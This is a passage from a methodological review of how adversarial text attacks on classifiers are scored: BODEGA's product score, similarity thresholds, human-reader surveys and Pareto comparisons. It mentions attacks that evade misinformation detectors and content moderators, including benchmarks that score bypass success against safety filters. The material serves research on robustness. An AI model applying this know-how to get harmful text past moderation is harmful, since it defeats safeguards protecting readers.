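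People rated 900 pairs of original and edited French sentences, and 1,200 pairs of English translations, for similarity of meaning. The scale ran from 0, for a completely different or meaningless sentence, to 5, for essentially equal meaning in two well-formed sentences. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

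| Sentences | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French originals and edits | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF was significantly better than METEOR in French but not in English. The French sample contained many swapped letters, which scores based on whole words handle badly, but chrF also came first, by a small margin, on the two attacks that replaced words.

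The best correlation, 0.586, leaves about two thirds of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The edits also changed at most three words, so the comparison doesn't show that chrF would recognise a faithful paraphrase with new wording throughout. One of the paper's examples shows how the score can mislead. "C'était en Juillet 1969" became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which a French reader would understand at once, but the source similarity was only 0.54. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The new translation omitted the month, but the relative loss was zero, probably because the human reference also began with "This is".

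### Why the threshold of 1 fails for classifiers

Translation quality can fall by degrees, but a predicted class either changes or doesn't. If a correct prediction becomes wrong, d is 1, and S = s + 1 exceeds 1 whenever the similarity s is above zero. In the film review, the swap from "best" to "worst" has an edit-distance similarity of about 0.93. If the experimenter takes the original label as the correct answer, the swap gets a sum of 1.93 and counts as a success. A completely different review that shared a few letters with the original would also count as a success if it made the prediction wrong.

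Michel and colleagues anticipated this and noted that anyone applying the sum to classification would have to adapt the success threshold. Suppose the new threshold is 1.8. An edit that leaves the prediction unchanged can score at most 1, so an edit passes only if it changes the prediction and its similarity is above 0.8. For classification, the adapted sum is therefore equivalent to setting a minimum similarity directly, and someone still has to choose that minimum.

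### Multiplying: the BODEGA score

Przybyła and colleagues built their combined score for BODEGA, a benchmark of attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation. The classifiers look for propaganda in single sentences, false claims presented with evidence, rumours in Twitter threads, and extreme partisanship in news articles. For each text,

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score.

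Confusion is 1 if the prediction changes and 0 if it doesn't. The semantic score is the BLEURT value, limited to the range 0 to 1. For a text of several sentences, a program pairs each sentence with its closest match in the other version and averages the BLEURT values. The character score is the edit-distance similarity. An edit that changes the prediction, with a semantic score of 0.8 and a character score of 0.9, scores 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. An attack's overall score is the average over all texts, with a 0 for each text whose prediction it couldn't change.

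The two similarity factors have different purposes. BLEURT's training data included contradictory sentences, and Przybyła and colleagues expected it to recognise small edits, such as a negation, that reverse the meaning. The character score is meant to handle look-alike symbols, which a reader may barely notice.

BODEGA requires a changed prediction and grades the similarity, whereas Morris and colleagues require a minimum similarity and count the changed predictions. Przybyła and colleagues saw no easy way to set a similarity threshold that guarantees the original label still applies, especially for a label as subtle as credibility. They ask how many words one could swap in a real news piece before it stops being credible.

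The average in BODEGA's untargeted setting includes texts the classifier initially got wrong, unlike the usual attack success rate, so a changed prediction counts even if it corrects an error. The targeted setting uses only misinformation that the classifier had recognised.

The order of multiplying and averaging matters. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, a 2020 paper on programs that rewrite text in another style, describes a naive system that beat the best existing methods when researchers averaged each quality over the whole test set before combining the averages. The naive system lost this advantage when they multiplied the scores for each sentence before averaging.

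The same trick would work on an attack benchmark. An attack could return half of the texts unchanged and replace the other half with an unrelated sentence that changes the prediction. Half of the predictions change and the average similarity is 0.5, so multiplying the two averages gives 0.25. But no text both changes the prediction and keeps its meaning, so the average of the per-text products is 0. Multiplying averages is safe only if the similarity average covers just the texts whose prediction changed, in which case the two calculations agree. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a report on a language model for content safety, defines its combined score as bypass success rate times semantic fidelity, so the meaning of that score also depends on which texts the fidelity figure covers.

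### Two attacks with the same score

An invented example shows how the formulas can disagree. Attack A changes the prediction for all 100 texts, with a similarity of 0.6 each time. Attack B changes only 60 predictions, but with a similarity of 1.0, and returns the other 40 texts unedited. (A similarity of exactly 1.0 is an idealisation, since every real edit changes something.)

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
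| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate with no constraint | 100% | 60% |
| Average product | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average sum | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Successes with a minimum similarity of 0.8 | 0 | 60 |
| Successes with a minimum similarity of 0.5 | 100 | 60 |

A and B have the same average product, 0.6 (100 × 0.6 / 100 for A and 60 × 1.0 / 100 for B). Their average sums are also equal, but each of B's 40 unedited texts adds 1 to B's total even though the attack did nothing to it. Adversarial gain with a step function would be 2.5 for each of A's edits and infinite for each of B's successful ones.

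With a minimum similarity of 0.8, A succeeds on no texts and B succeeds on 60. With a minimum of 0.5, A wins easily. Supporters of combined scores can cite this reversal as a good reason to avoid thresholds, since a small disagreement about the cutoff can change the winner. Supporters of thresholds can reply that if a similarity of 0.6 means the text now makes a different claim, A has produced no adversarial examples, and a score that ranks it level with B is wrong.

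### What a single score does well

A combined score produces a single ranking that penalizes both attacks that change the text too much and attacks that rarely change the prediction. In BODEGA's untargeted tests on news articles, SCPN, an attack that paraphrases whole texts, changed 82% of the predictions, and only one of the other seven attacks changed more. But SCPN's average semantic score was 0.09 and its character score 0.02, so its output had almost nothing in common with the articles, and its combined BODEGA score was 0.00.

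Reporting success and similarity separately can also make a cautious attack look better than it is. An attack that succeeds on only a few texts may have succeeded on the easy ones, where a small edit was enough, so its average similarity is high. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues left attacks with much lower success rates out of their comparison of text quality, which required another cutoff. A combined score counts the failures as zeros. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) used BODEGA to compare five attacks with a limit of 50 queries per text. On fact-checking with BERT as the target classifier, BeamAttack had the highest average semantic score, 0.90, but it changed only 10% of the predictions and had the lowest BODEGA score, 0.09.

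A combined score can be reported alongside its parts. Both BODEGA papers publish the share of changed predictions, the semantic score and the character score next to the product, so a reader who dislikes the formula can apply another. Michel and colleagues recommended always reporting both parts of their sum, and adding the sum only when a single number is needed.

There is also some evidence that edits with high BODEGA scores preserve meaning. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring edits in each of the four tasks, all from one strong attack on their weakest classifier. They judged that 82.5% kept the original meaning, or changed it too little or in too minor a place to matter. That share is likely to be lower among edits with lower scores. The failures were spread unevenly across the tasks, with none among the propaganda edits, one among the news edits, five among the fact-checking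 edits and eight among the rumour edits.

In one of the fact-checking failures, the attack changed the year of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* in the claim from 1986 to 1987, while the evidence still gave 1986. A one-digit edit like this has a character score above 0.99. But the evidence now contradicts the claim, so if the classifier correctly accepted the original, it was also correct to reject the edited version.

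### The exchange rate inside the formula

Every combined score implies a rate at which evasion makes up for lost meaning. In a sum, ten more changed predictions per 100 texts make up for a drop of 0.1 in average similarity. In a product, the trade is proportional, so an attack that raises its number of changed predictions by half, say from 40 to 60, can let similarity fall by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, and keep its score. Neither rate comes from asking readers or moderators what they would accept. A threshold is at least an explicit choice that others can dispute, whereas finding the rate implied by a product takes some algebra.

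BODEGA's character score makes the rate harder to defend. In the invented sentence "The drug is safe.", inserting "not" adds four characters, counting the space, and makes the text 21 characters long, so the character score is 1 − 4/21, or 0.81. Replacing "safe" with "harmless" takes six character edits and also gives 21 characters, so the score is 1 − 6/21, or 0.71. As with "worst" and "top" in the film review, the edit that reverses the meaning gets the higher score.

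BLEURT is supposed to correct for this, but it may not do so fully. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) includes an example of a sentence that was both paraphrased and negated. BLEURT-20, the version used in BODEGA, gave it 0.67. If the "not safe" edit received the same value, its product would be 0.81 × 0.67, or 0.54, and the "harmless" edit would need a BLEURT value of at least 0.76 to match it. It might not reach that. In BODEGA's untargeted propaganda tests, which also use single sentences, the average semantic score of successful edits was between 0.65 and 0.79 for every attack except SCPN, which scored lower.

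The same effect appears in a real tie. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion compared BERT-ATTACK, which replaces single words, with their own attack, TREPAT, which uses longer rephrasings generated by a language model. On propaganda, with BERT as the target classifier, both scored 0.2307.

| | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed predictions | 34.6% | 38.7% |
| Semantic score | 0.722 | 0.712 |
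| Character score | 0.919 | 0.816 |
| BODEGA score | 0.2307 | 0.2307 |
| Product without the character score | 0.250 | 0.276 |

Without the character score, TREPAT would be about 10% ahead. Two linguists also favoured TREPAT when they compared its edits with those of the strongest rival attack. In the propaganda task, with results pooled across four target classifiers, they judged TREPAT's edits better at preserving meaning in 64% of the cases where they had a preference. In one pair, BERT-ATTACK changed only one word, but it replaced the newspaper name "Guardian" with "forward". TREPAT changed more of the text, including "verified facts" to "confirmed data", but kept the meaning. The linguists' preference suggests that the tie was partly due to a penalty for visible rewording, though their comparison also included other attacks. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion had asked for human judgments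 because BODEGA-style automatic measures had matched readers' judgments poorly in a 2024 contest.

Text length also changes the exchange rate. The propaganda sentences average 24 words and the news articles 709, so the same word swap lowers the character score about 29 times as much in a sentence as in an article. This is reasonable for news, where articles repeat their message and one altered word seldom matters, but it works badly for rumours. A Twitter thread averages 320 words, but the replies often drift off topic, and changing a word or two in the first post can change what the whole thread is about.

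One formula is unlikely to suit every task. *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer* (2018) notes that different kinds of rewriting may need different degrees of meaning preservation. Przybyła and colleagues suggest weighting the factors in their own score differently for each type of text, and acknowledge that finding the right weights would require a study with human annotators. That is much the same work as calibrating a threshold, so the combined score only postpones the need for human ratings.

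A product also depends on calibration, because it treats a similarity of 0.6 as worth exactly 60% of a perfect score. Tacheny's comparison of embedding models showed that the same raw value can mean very different things. If human ratings showed that attack A's 0.6 corresponded to 0.4, its average product would fall from 0.60 to 0.40 and it would lose to B. Researchers can adjust a threshold to a new scale so that it still accepts the same edits, but a product's rankings can change whenever someone replaces the similarity model.

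Designers of a combined score can at least make the trade-off between evasion and meaning preservation explicit. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a contest on attacking models that answer questions about images. The score multiplied the damage to the answers by the similarity of the images and by 0.99ˣ, a penalty for altering the text, where x is the amount of change. Each extra unit of change takes 1% off the score, and 69 units halve it. Contestants could see this penalty in advance, although the choice of 1% is as arbitrary as a similarity threshold.

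*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for content moderation, uses both designs. To score a rewriting strategy, it multiplies each text's evasion result, 0 or 1, by a graded rating of whether the harmful intent is still recognisable, then averages the products. Its headline success rate instead counts the texts that evade the moderator and have a rating of at least 0.5. A rewrite that evades the moderator with a rating of 0.5 therefore counts as much as one rated 1.0 in the success rate, but half as much in the score that guides the search.

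## The case for making human readers the test

Thresholds and combined scores need human ratings to show that they measure meaning. A third view uses readers' judgment as the test. Readers must still understand the text's intended meaning and, if it has to pass as ordinary writing, must not suspect tampering.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) argues for testing on human readers because of what attackers want. Fake news and phishing emails have to get past a filter, but their real targets are people. A hateful post that evades the filter achieves little if it no longer reads as hateful. The same is true of a fake news story about "Donald Hobo", a name that one attack produced.

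Few attacks had been tested this way. Of the 15 attack papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, three used no human judges and nine used 2 to 20.

### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-level attacks, with their inventors' default settings, on classifiers trained on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and Yelp business reviews. The attacks produced 25,283 edits that changed the prediction. The survey used texts of up to 50 words.

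The 378 participants filled in a three-part online questionnaire. In the first part, each participant saw five adversarial texts and five untouched reviews, one at a time and in random order, and never two versions of the same review. For each text, the participant

- labelled it positive or negative,
- said whether it respected the rules of grammar,
- rated the clarity of its meaning from 1 to 4,
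- judged whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it, and
- if they suspected a computer, marked the words they thought it had changed.

In the second part, participants saw four more adversarial texts and had to find the changed words, knowing how many there were. In the third part, they saw the same four texts next to the originals and rated, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), whether the edit had added grammar errors and whether it had kept the meaning.

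| Attack | Readers gave the expected label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning kept (1–4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
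| All adversarial texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Untouched reviews | 88.78% | 21.43% | not asked |

FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack. Readers gave the expected label least often for BAE and CLARE, at rates little above the 50% that guessing would give. Both attacks take their replacement words from a language model, which can suggest words with the opposite meaning. For the last four attacks in the table, the share of expected labels was not significantly lower than for untouched reviews.

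The Kuleshov attack preserved labels better than it preserved meaning. Readers gave the expected label to 86.8% of its texts, but rated their meaning preservation at only 2.09, where 2 stood for "somehow".

### Why 28% is not the attacks' error rate

Readers gave the wrong label to 28% of the adversarial texts, but also to 11% of the unaltered reviews. Some reviews are ambiguous, some labels in the datasets are wrong, and some readers are careless. The attacks can account for only the difference, about 17 percentage points.

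The baseline is fair because it uses the original versions of reviews that the attacks had successfully edited. Such reviews may be harder to label than average, so a baseline of random reviews could have made the attacks look worse than they were.

Even the 17 points can't be read directly as the share of texts whose label changed. Suppose the attacks reversed the sentiment of a share r of the texts, and readers otherwise made mistakes at the usual rate of 0.112. Then

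0.888r + 0.112(1 − r) = 0.281,

which gives an r of about 22%. But an edit can also leave a review with no clear sentiment, so that readers have to guess. If that happened to a share u and no text was reversed, then

0.5u + 0.112(1 − u) = 0.281,

and u is about 44%. The real attacks presumably did some of both. Asking for a label can't separate the two cases unless readers can also answer "neither", which this questionnaire didn't allow.

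### How readers filtered Adversarial GLUE

Human judgment can also decide which adversarial texts belong in a benchmark. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used it this way in *Adversarial GLUE* for five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They generated edits against three classifiers and then filtered them in two stages.

The automatic stage kept an edit only if it fooled all three classifiers. It also removed word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words, and kept only the sentence-level edits with the highest BERTScore.

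The human stage began by training 100 crowd workers for each task. They labelled 20 ordinary examples and saw the right answer after each one. Only those with at least 85% correct could continue, which left 70 workers for film reviews and 33 for MNLI. Five of them then labelled each adversarial text, which stayed if at least four chose the original label.

Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the human annotators. Their own breakdown for the word-level attacks doesn't support this. The last column of the table below is computed from their figures.

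| Task | Removed before readers saw it | Removed because readers disagreed | Removed because the label changed | Kept | Kept, as a share of what readers saw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 77.6% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 47% |
| MNLI | 80.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 29% |
| RTE | 77.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 42% |
| QNLI | 82.1% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 30% |
| QQP | 84.7% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 32% |

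RTE and MNLI test whether one sentence follows from another, QNLI tests whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP tests whether two questions are equivalent. Most of the loss came from the automatic stage, where many edits were rejected for failing to fool all three classifiers, a criterion unrelated to meaning. Between 29% and 47% of the texts that readers saw survived. In every task, disagreement among readers removed more texts than a changed label did.

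Some unaltered texts would also have failed the filter. When Wang, Xu and colleagues tested the qualified workers on 100 ordinary examples per task, the majority vote was right for 95% of the film reviews and 85% of the MNLI pairs. A text can't pass the filter if the majority is wrong, so the 29% for MNLI should be compared with a maximum of about 85% rather than 100%.

Texts that met the requirement for readers' agreement were still hard for classifiers. ELECTRA, a language model that the attacks had not targeted, fell from an average score of 93.16 on ordinary GLUE to 41.69 on the finished benchmark, which also includes test cases written by people. This drop is a poor guide to how often a typical attack works, because the filter had selected for texts that fool several models.

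### Suspicion is separate from meaning

The swap from "best" to "worst" reads naturally, although it reverses the film review. Writing "b3st" instead would keep the meaning but look odd.

In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers found BAE's texts among the least suspicious, but those texts tied for the worst at keeping the label. Kuleshov's texts were among the best at keeping the label, but readers suspected nearly two thirds of them. A test of meaning alone would therefore rank Kuleshov far above BAE, and a test of suspicion alone would rank it far below.

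Dyrmishi and colleagues report label and suspicion results separately, so we can only estimate a range for the share of texts that passed both tests. Readers gave the expected label to 72% of the adversarial texts and did not suspect 40% of them, so between 12% and 40% passed both. For untouched reviews, the range is 67% to 79%.

Readers suspected a computer was involved more often when a text's meaning was unclear. They did so for 86.8% of the adversarial texts whose meaning they called "not clear" and 25.5% of those they called "very clear". They were also more suspicious of texts with more changed words, but the number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether they gave the expected label.

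Dyrmishi and colleagues' findings on grammar are stranger. They report that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammar errors and saw fewer errors when an attack had changed more words. Of all nine attacks, BERT-Attack had the fewest errors when readers saw its texts alone, but the most added errors when they also saw the originals. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means that it has no errors. All three oddities would disappear if the analysis had mistakenly counted "yes" as reporting errors. Such a mistake seems likely, so the conclusion that grammar errors don't make readers suspicious is doubtful.

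Whether readers' suspicion matters depends on the attacker's goal. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, call for tests that reflect the goals of real attackers. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, cite that paper's example of someone trying to get an insult past a content filter. The insult works even if readers see the odd spelling. Tonni and colleagues contrast this with fake reviews and phishing emails, which fail if the reader notices something wrong.

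### Grading suspicion from 1 to 5

Earlier researchers had asked only whether a computer had altered a text, yes or no. Tonni and colleagues considered this too crude. One attack in their study changed "graced with" to "gaced with" in a film review, which could easily be a human typo. Another changed "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies" in the same review, which is very unlikely to be a typo.

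The researchers attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews with GeneticAttack, TextFooler, BAE and the Pruthi attack, which introduces misspellings. Mechanical Turk workers then scored about 3,000 texts, a fifth of them unaltered, on a scale from 1 ("very confident" that a human wrote the text with no computer alteration) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer had altered it), with 3 meaning uncertain. No worker saw two versions of the same review.

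| Texts | Mean suspicion (1–5) | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 2 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched reviews | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| GeneticAttack | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Pruthi | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |
| All adversarial texts | 2.42 | 27% | 71% |

Every average is on the human side of 3. GeneticAttack and TextFooler fell just short of a statistically significant difference from untouched reviews.

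The last two columns show how much a yes-or-no figure depends on the cutoff. If only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of the adversarial texts. If every score above 1 counts, they suspected 71%. Tonni and colleagues note that the higher figure is closer to the 60% found by Dyrmishi and colleagues, but the results for untouched texts are much further apart, at 61% with the same cutoff and 21% in the earlier survey. With either cutoff, readers suspected adversarial texts only 10 percentage points more often than untouched ones, compared with 39 points in the earlier survey.

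The studies' designs may explain part of this difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across levels of editing, up to 40% of the words, so heavily edited texts may have been more common in their sample than in the attacks' normal output. They also asked readers about grammar and clarity just before asking whether a text seemed suspicious, which may have drawn attention to flaws.

Suspicion was also nearly unrelated to the automatic scores. Tonni and colleagues compared the ratings with eleven similarity measures, including BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT, and the strongest correlation was −0.14. Ratings from single readers are noisy, which weakens any correlation. Even without that noise, there is little reason to expect a similarity score to predict suspicion, because it compares an edit with the original, which someone reading a suspicious email never sees.

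They also trained a program to predict suspicion, and its predictions correlated with readers' scores at 0.515. When they added it to TextFooler as an extra constraint, readers compared 23 pairs of edits and found the constrained version more human in 18. The readers didn't judge whether the constrained edits kept the meaning. One of these edits replaced "boring" with "tedium", which made the sentence ungrammatical but left its message much the same.

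### The cost of asking people

The usual objection to human testing is practical. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls human measures inefficient and expensive and uses automatic substitutes.

This objection is right about the search, because an attack may try thousands of versions of one text and nobody can ask a reader about each. But an evaluation only needs readers for a random sample of the final texts. With 400 randomly chosen texts, the estimated share that keep their meaning will be within about five percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. Tonni and colleagues paid 13 US cents per rating, based on an estimate of a minute per text. At that rate, five ratings for each of 400 short reviews would cost $260 before the platform's fees, compared with over $16,000 for all 25,283 edits that Dyrmishi and colleagues generated. Harder tasks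 cost more. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), which tests reading comprehension, paid annotators 40 pence per example, and comparing two versions of a long news article would take several minutes.

The edits that readers rate have to be a random sample of the attack's output. Rating only the best edits shows how good an attack can be, but not how good it usually is. The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues covered different levels of editing equally, and even that makes its overall averages hard to apply to an attack's normal output.

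Many studies use samples that are too small. *Q-FAKER* (2025) had four people rate 50 random pairs of texts from each of two datasets. On one dataset, the raters' label accuracy was 0.84 for the originals and 0.82 for the adversarial texts. With 50 texts, the margin of error on the second figure is about 11 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a real loss of several points.

Skipping human judgment has risks too. In a 2024 contest, readers found that only 7% of one team's edits kept the meaning, as the team reports in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025).

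### When readers disagree

Readers often disagree, especially about suspicion. Tonni and colleagues collected three scores for each of 315 texts and calculated their average distance from the middle score. This distance is 0 if all three readers agree and 1.33 if one answers 1 and another 5. It averaged 0.61 across the texts, and all three readers agreed on only 43 of them. Three of the researchers' colleagues, all native English speakers, agreed no more closely on a smaller sample, where the average was 0.65.

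The readers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Their value was 0.61, and the expected value would be about 0.70 if three readers picked scores at random, in the proportions that readers used overall. Chance is a better comparison than the one Tonni and colleagues use, which places 0.61 a little under halfway between perfect agreement and maximal disagreement. With so little agreement, a single score is very weak evidence about a single text. The averages in the table above are more reliable because each covers hundreds of texts.

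Judgments about labels are much more consistent, and adding raters makes them more accurate. In *Adversarial GLUE*'s tests on ordinary examples, individual workers were right on 89.2% of the film reviews and the majority vote on 95%. For MNLI, voting raised accuracy from 80.4% to 85%. Voting corrects individual readers' mistakes but can't settle the label of a truly ambiguous text.

The researcher must then decide what to do with texts that readers disagree about. Wang, Xu and colleagues removed them, which suits a benchmark that needs one right answer per text. But removing them when evaluating an attack would overstate its success if the attack makes text hard to understand. It is safer to count them as failures and apply the same rule to unaltered texts, since readers will disagree about some of those too.

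### What the raters are asked

Human ratings depend on what readers expect as well as on the wording of the question, which Morris and colleagues had warned about. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group of readers, truthfully, that most of the texts were computer-altered, the mean suspicion score of the untouched reviews rose from 2.05 to 2.42, the same score that adversarial texts had received without the warning. The score of the adversarial texts rose to 2.64, and the order of the attacks stayed the same. The absolute level of suspicion is therefore hard to interpret, but comparisons between groups of texts rated under the same instructions are more robust.

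Some studies test meaning indirectly. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, two annotators read only the altered passage and answered a question about it. A correct answer shows that the passage kept the information needed for that question. *Breaking the Reviewer* tested suspicion with two tasks. Readers were asked whether they noticed tampering in a scientific paper and then, once told that it had been altered, whether they could find the altered paragraph. They often sensed that something was wrong but couldn't say where.

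Studies of lie detection have asked raters a less direct question. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues had people and a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrite true and invented personal stories so that a classifier would mistake one kind for the other. A separate group of 349 raters then read a three-sentence summary of each original story and rated from 1 to 5 whether a version of the story "follows realistically from the summary". In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 people had answered the same question and rated the altered texts as realistic as the originals.

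In the 2026 study, the originals scored 3.56, the human rewrites 3.15 and Llama's rewrites 3.66. An original keeps its own meaning perfectly, so its score of 3.56 shows that the question also measures other things, such as how well the summary fits and how plausible the story sounds. Llama's 3.66 might look mediocre on its own, but compared with the originals' score, Llama's rewrites look as faithful as this question can show. A rewrite could still alter any detail that the summary leaves out.

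Pfründer and colleagues then dropped the lowest-rated human rewrites one by one until the rest no longer differed clearly from the originals. They removed 70 of the 293 human rewrites and none of Llama's. The procedure makes the group averages comparable, but it doesn't check each text. A rewrite by Llama that changed the story stayed in the study because Llama's other rewrites had scored well.

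## The case for reporting evasion and meaning separately

Human ratings can show how much meaning an edit lost, but not how much loss is acceptable in return for a changed prediction. The acceptable loss depends on what the edited texts are for, so some researchers report evasion and meaning preservation separately, in a table or a curve, and let users of the results decide how to weigh them.

People also disagree when the purpose is the same. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which the counterfactuals that 20 crowd workers preferred matched those chosen for closeness to the original in only 63.81% of cases. These counterfactuals changed feature values, not text. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) recommends offering several counterfactuals that balance the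 criteria differently, so that users can apply their own priorities. This helps only if users can see how the options differ.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some comparisons need no weighing. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both counts and strictly better on one. The Pareto front is the set of methods that no other method dominates. Here are four invented methods:

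| Method | Changed predictions | Average similarity | On the front? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 0.60 | yes |
| B | 70% | 0.85 | yes |
| C | 60% | 0.80 | no, B dominates it |
| D | 40% | 0.95 | yes |

Someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose C. But ranking A, B and D requires a stated preference between evasion and similarity. If a user weights evasion by w and similarity by 1 − w and adds the weighted scores, D comes first when w is below 0.25, B when it is between 0.25 and about 0.56, and A when it is higher.

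A method can also be on the front without having the highest weighted sum at any value of w. If B's similarity were 0.72, no other method would dominate it, but at every value of w, A or D would have a higher sum.

Anyone who needs a single method must still choose one from the front. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) used a published rule to choose among the 11 candidates on its front, each a sequence of attacks. The rule rescales both measures, finds each candidate's distance from the best values on the front (d⁺) and from the worst (d⁻), and selects the candidate with the highest d⁻/(d⁺ + d⁻). In the invented example, with both measures rescaled to run from 0 to 1, B would score 0.65, and A and D would each score 0.5. The rule tends to favour compromises, which is itself a preference, but others can see and dispute it.

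### HydraText

*Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces HydraText, a word-replacement attack that uses dominance to choose between versions of a text. It compares them on two main objectives, evasion and the number of changed words. The evasion objective is 1 if the prediction has changed, and otherwise 1 minus the classifier's probability for the correct class. Similarity between sentence embeddings only breaks ties. The search keeps a pool of versions, none of which dominates another, so a version with few changes can stay in the pool even if it hasn't yet changed the prediction.

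All successful versions have the same evasion value, so the one with the fewest changed words dominates the rest. HydraText can therefore return one text per input. Nobody has to choose weights, because the priorities are fixed: a changed prediction comes first, then few changed words, then similarity. In the film review, "top" and "worst" are equally good replacements by word count, so only the similarity score could distinguish them.

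Liu and colleagues tested HydraText on five datasets with three classifiers each, and counted any edit that changed more than 25% of the words as a failure. In the 15 tests where attacks could see the classifier's probabilities, HydraText always had the highest average similarity. It also had the highest success rate in nine of them, including one tie. In the other six, at least one of its four rivals succeeded more often, by up to 3 percentage points.

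One of those six tests used a convolutional neural network and AG News, a set of news articles sorted into four topics. TextFooler succeeded on 89.96% of the texts with an average similarity of 0.708, and HydraText succeeded on 87.14% with an average similarity of 0.771. Neither method was better on both measures, so HydraText is the better choice only for someone who would give up 2.8 percentage points of success for a 0.063 gain in similarity.

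Adding criteria makes dominance rarer. PWWS, one of the methods compared with HydraText, needed the fewest classifier queries in all 15 tests, so HydraText would never dominate it if the number of queries were also a criterion.

Attacks with good automatic scores also changed many of the labels that people gave the texts. Five volunteers labelled edited film reviews from attacks on BERT, and their majority vote matched the original label for 77.78% of HydraText's edits, 66.67% of PSO's and 62.96% of GADe's. If the 400 rated texts were split evenly among the three attacks, HydraText's lead over PSO is barely larger than the margin of error.

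### Comparing attacks at equal strength

Reporting evasion and meaning separately can make an attack that succeeds only on easy texts look better than it is. When Chen, Xiao and Liang removed parts of their method, the success rate on a set of Yahoo questions fell from 56.5% to about 28%, but the average share of changed words also fell, from 4.4% to about 3.4%. The full method therefore doesn't beat the weaker versions on both measures, although it might need no more changes than they do on the same easy texts.

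*Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) reduced this problem by tuning each attack to roughly the same strength. They held that an adversarial text should fool the classifier, resemble the original, read naturally and keep the original's label. They measured the first three automatically and argued that only people can judge the fourth. For Yelp reviews, they compared attacks at settings that lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 90%, 80% or 70%. They calculated word overlap and fluency only for texts that fooled the classifier, because failed attacks that left the text unedited would have raised the averages.

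The table shows results at the strongest setting for short Yelp reviews. The classifier, a recurrent neural network, had an accuracy of 96.8% before the attacks. Both similarity measures are multiplied by 100.

| Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Word overlap (BLEU) | Embedding similarity | Readers gave the original label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 | 69% |
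| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 | 57% |
| TYC | 75.3% | 41.2 | −7.6 | 33% |
| DeepFool | 72.1% | 3.1 | −28.5 | not rated |

TextFooler dominates HotFlip and TYC. It doesn't dominate DeepFool, whose output was largely incoherent, because DeepFool lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points. Under dominance, a tiny advantage counts as much as a large one. Xu and colleagues avoided this by treating accuracies near 70% as equal, which again requires someone to decide how close to 70% an accuracy must be.

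Readers gave the original label to only 69% of even TextFooler's edited reviews, clearly below the 86% for a sample of unedited reviews, though each figure comes from only 50 texts. They also called 81% of HotFlip's edits bad paraphrases, despite their high word overlap with the originals. Xu and colleagues conclude that all the attacks "cheat" to some extent by reversing the sentiment.

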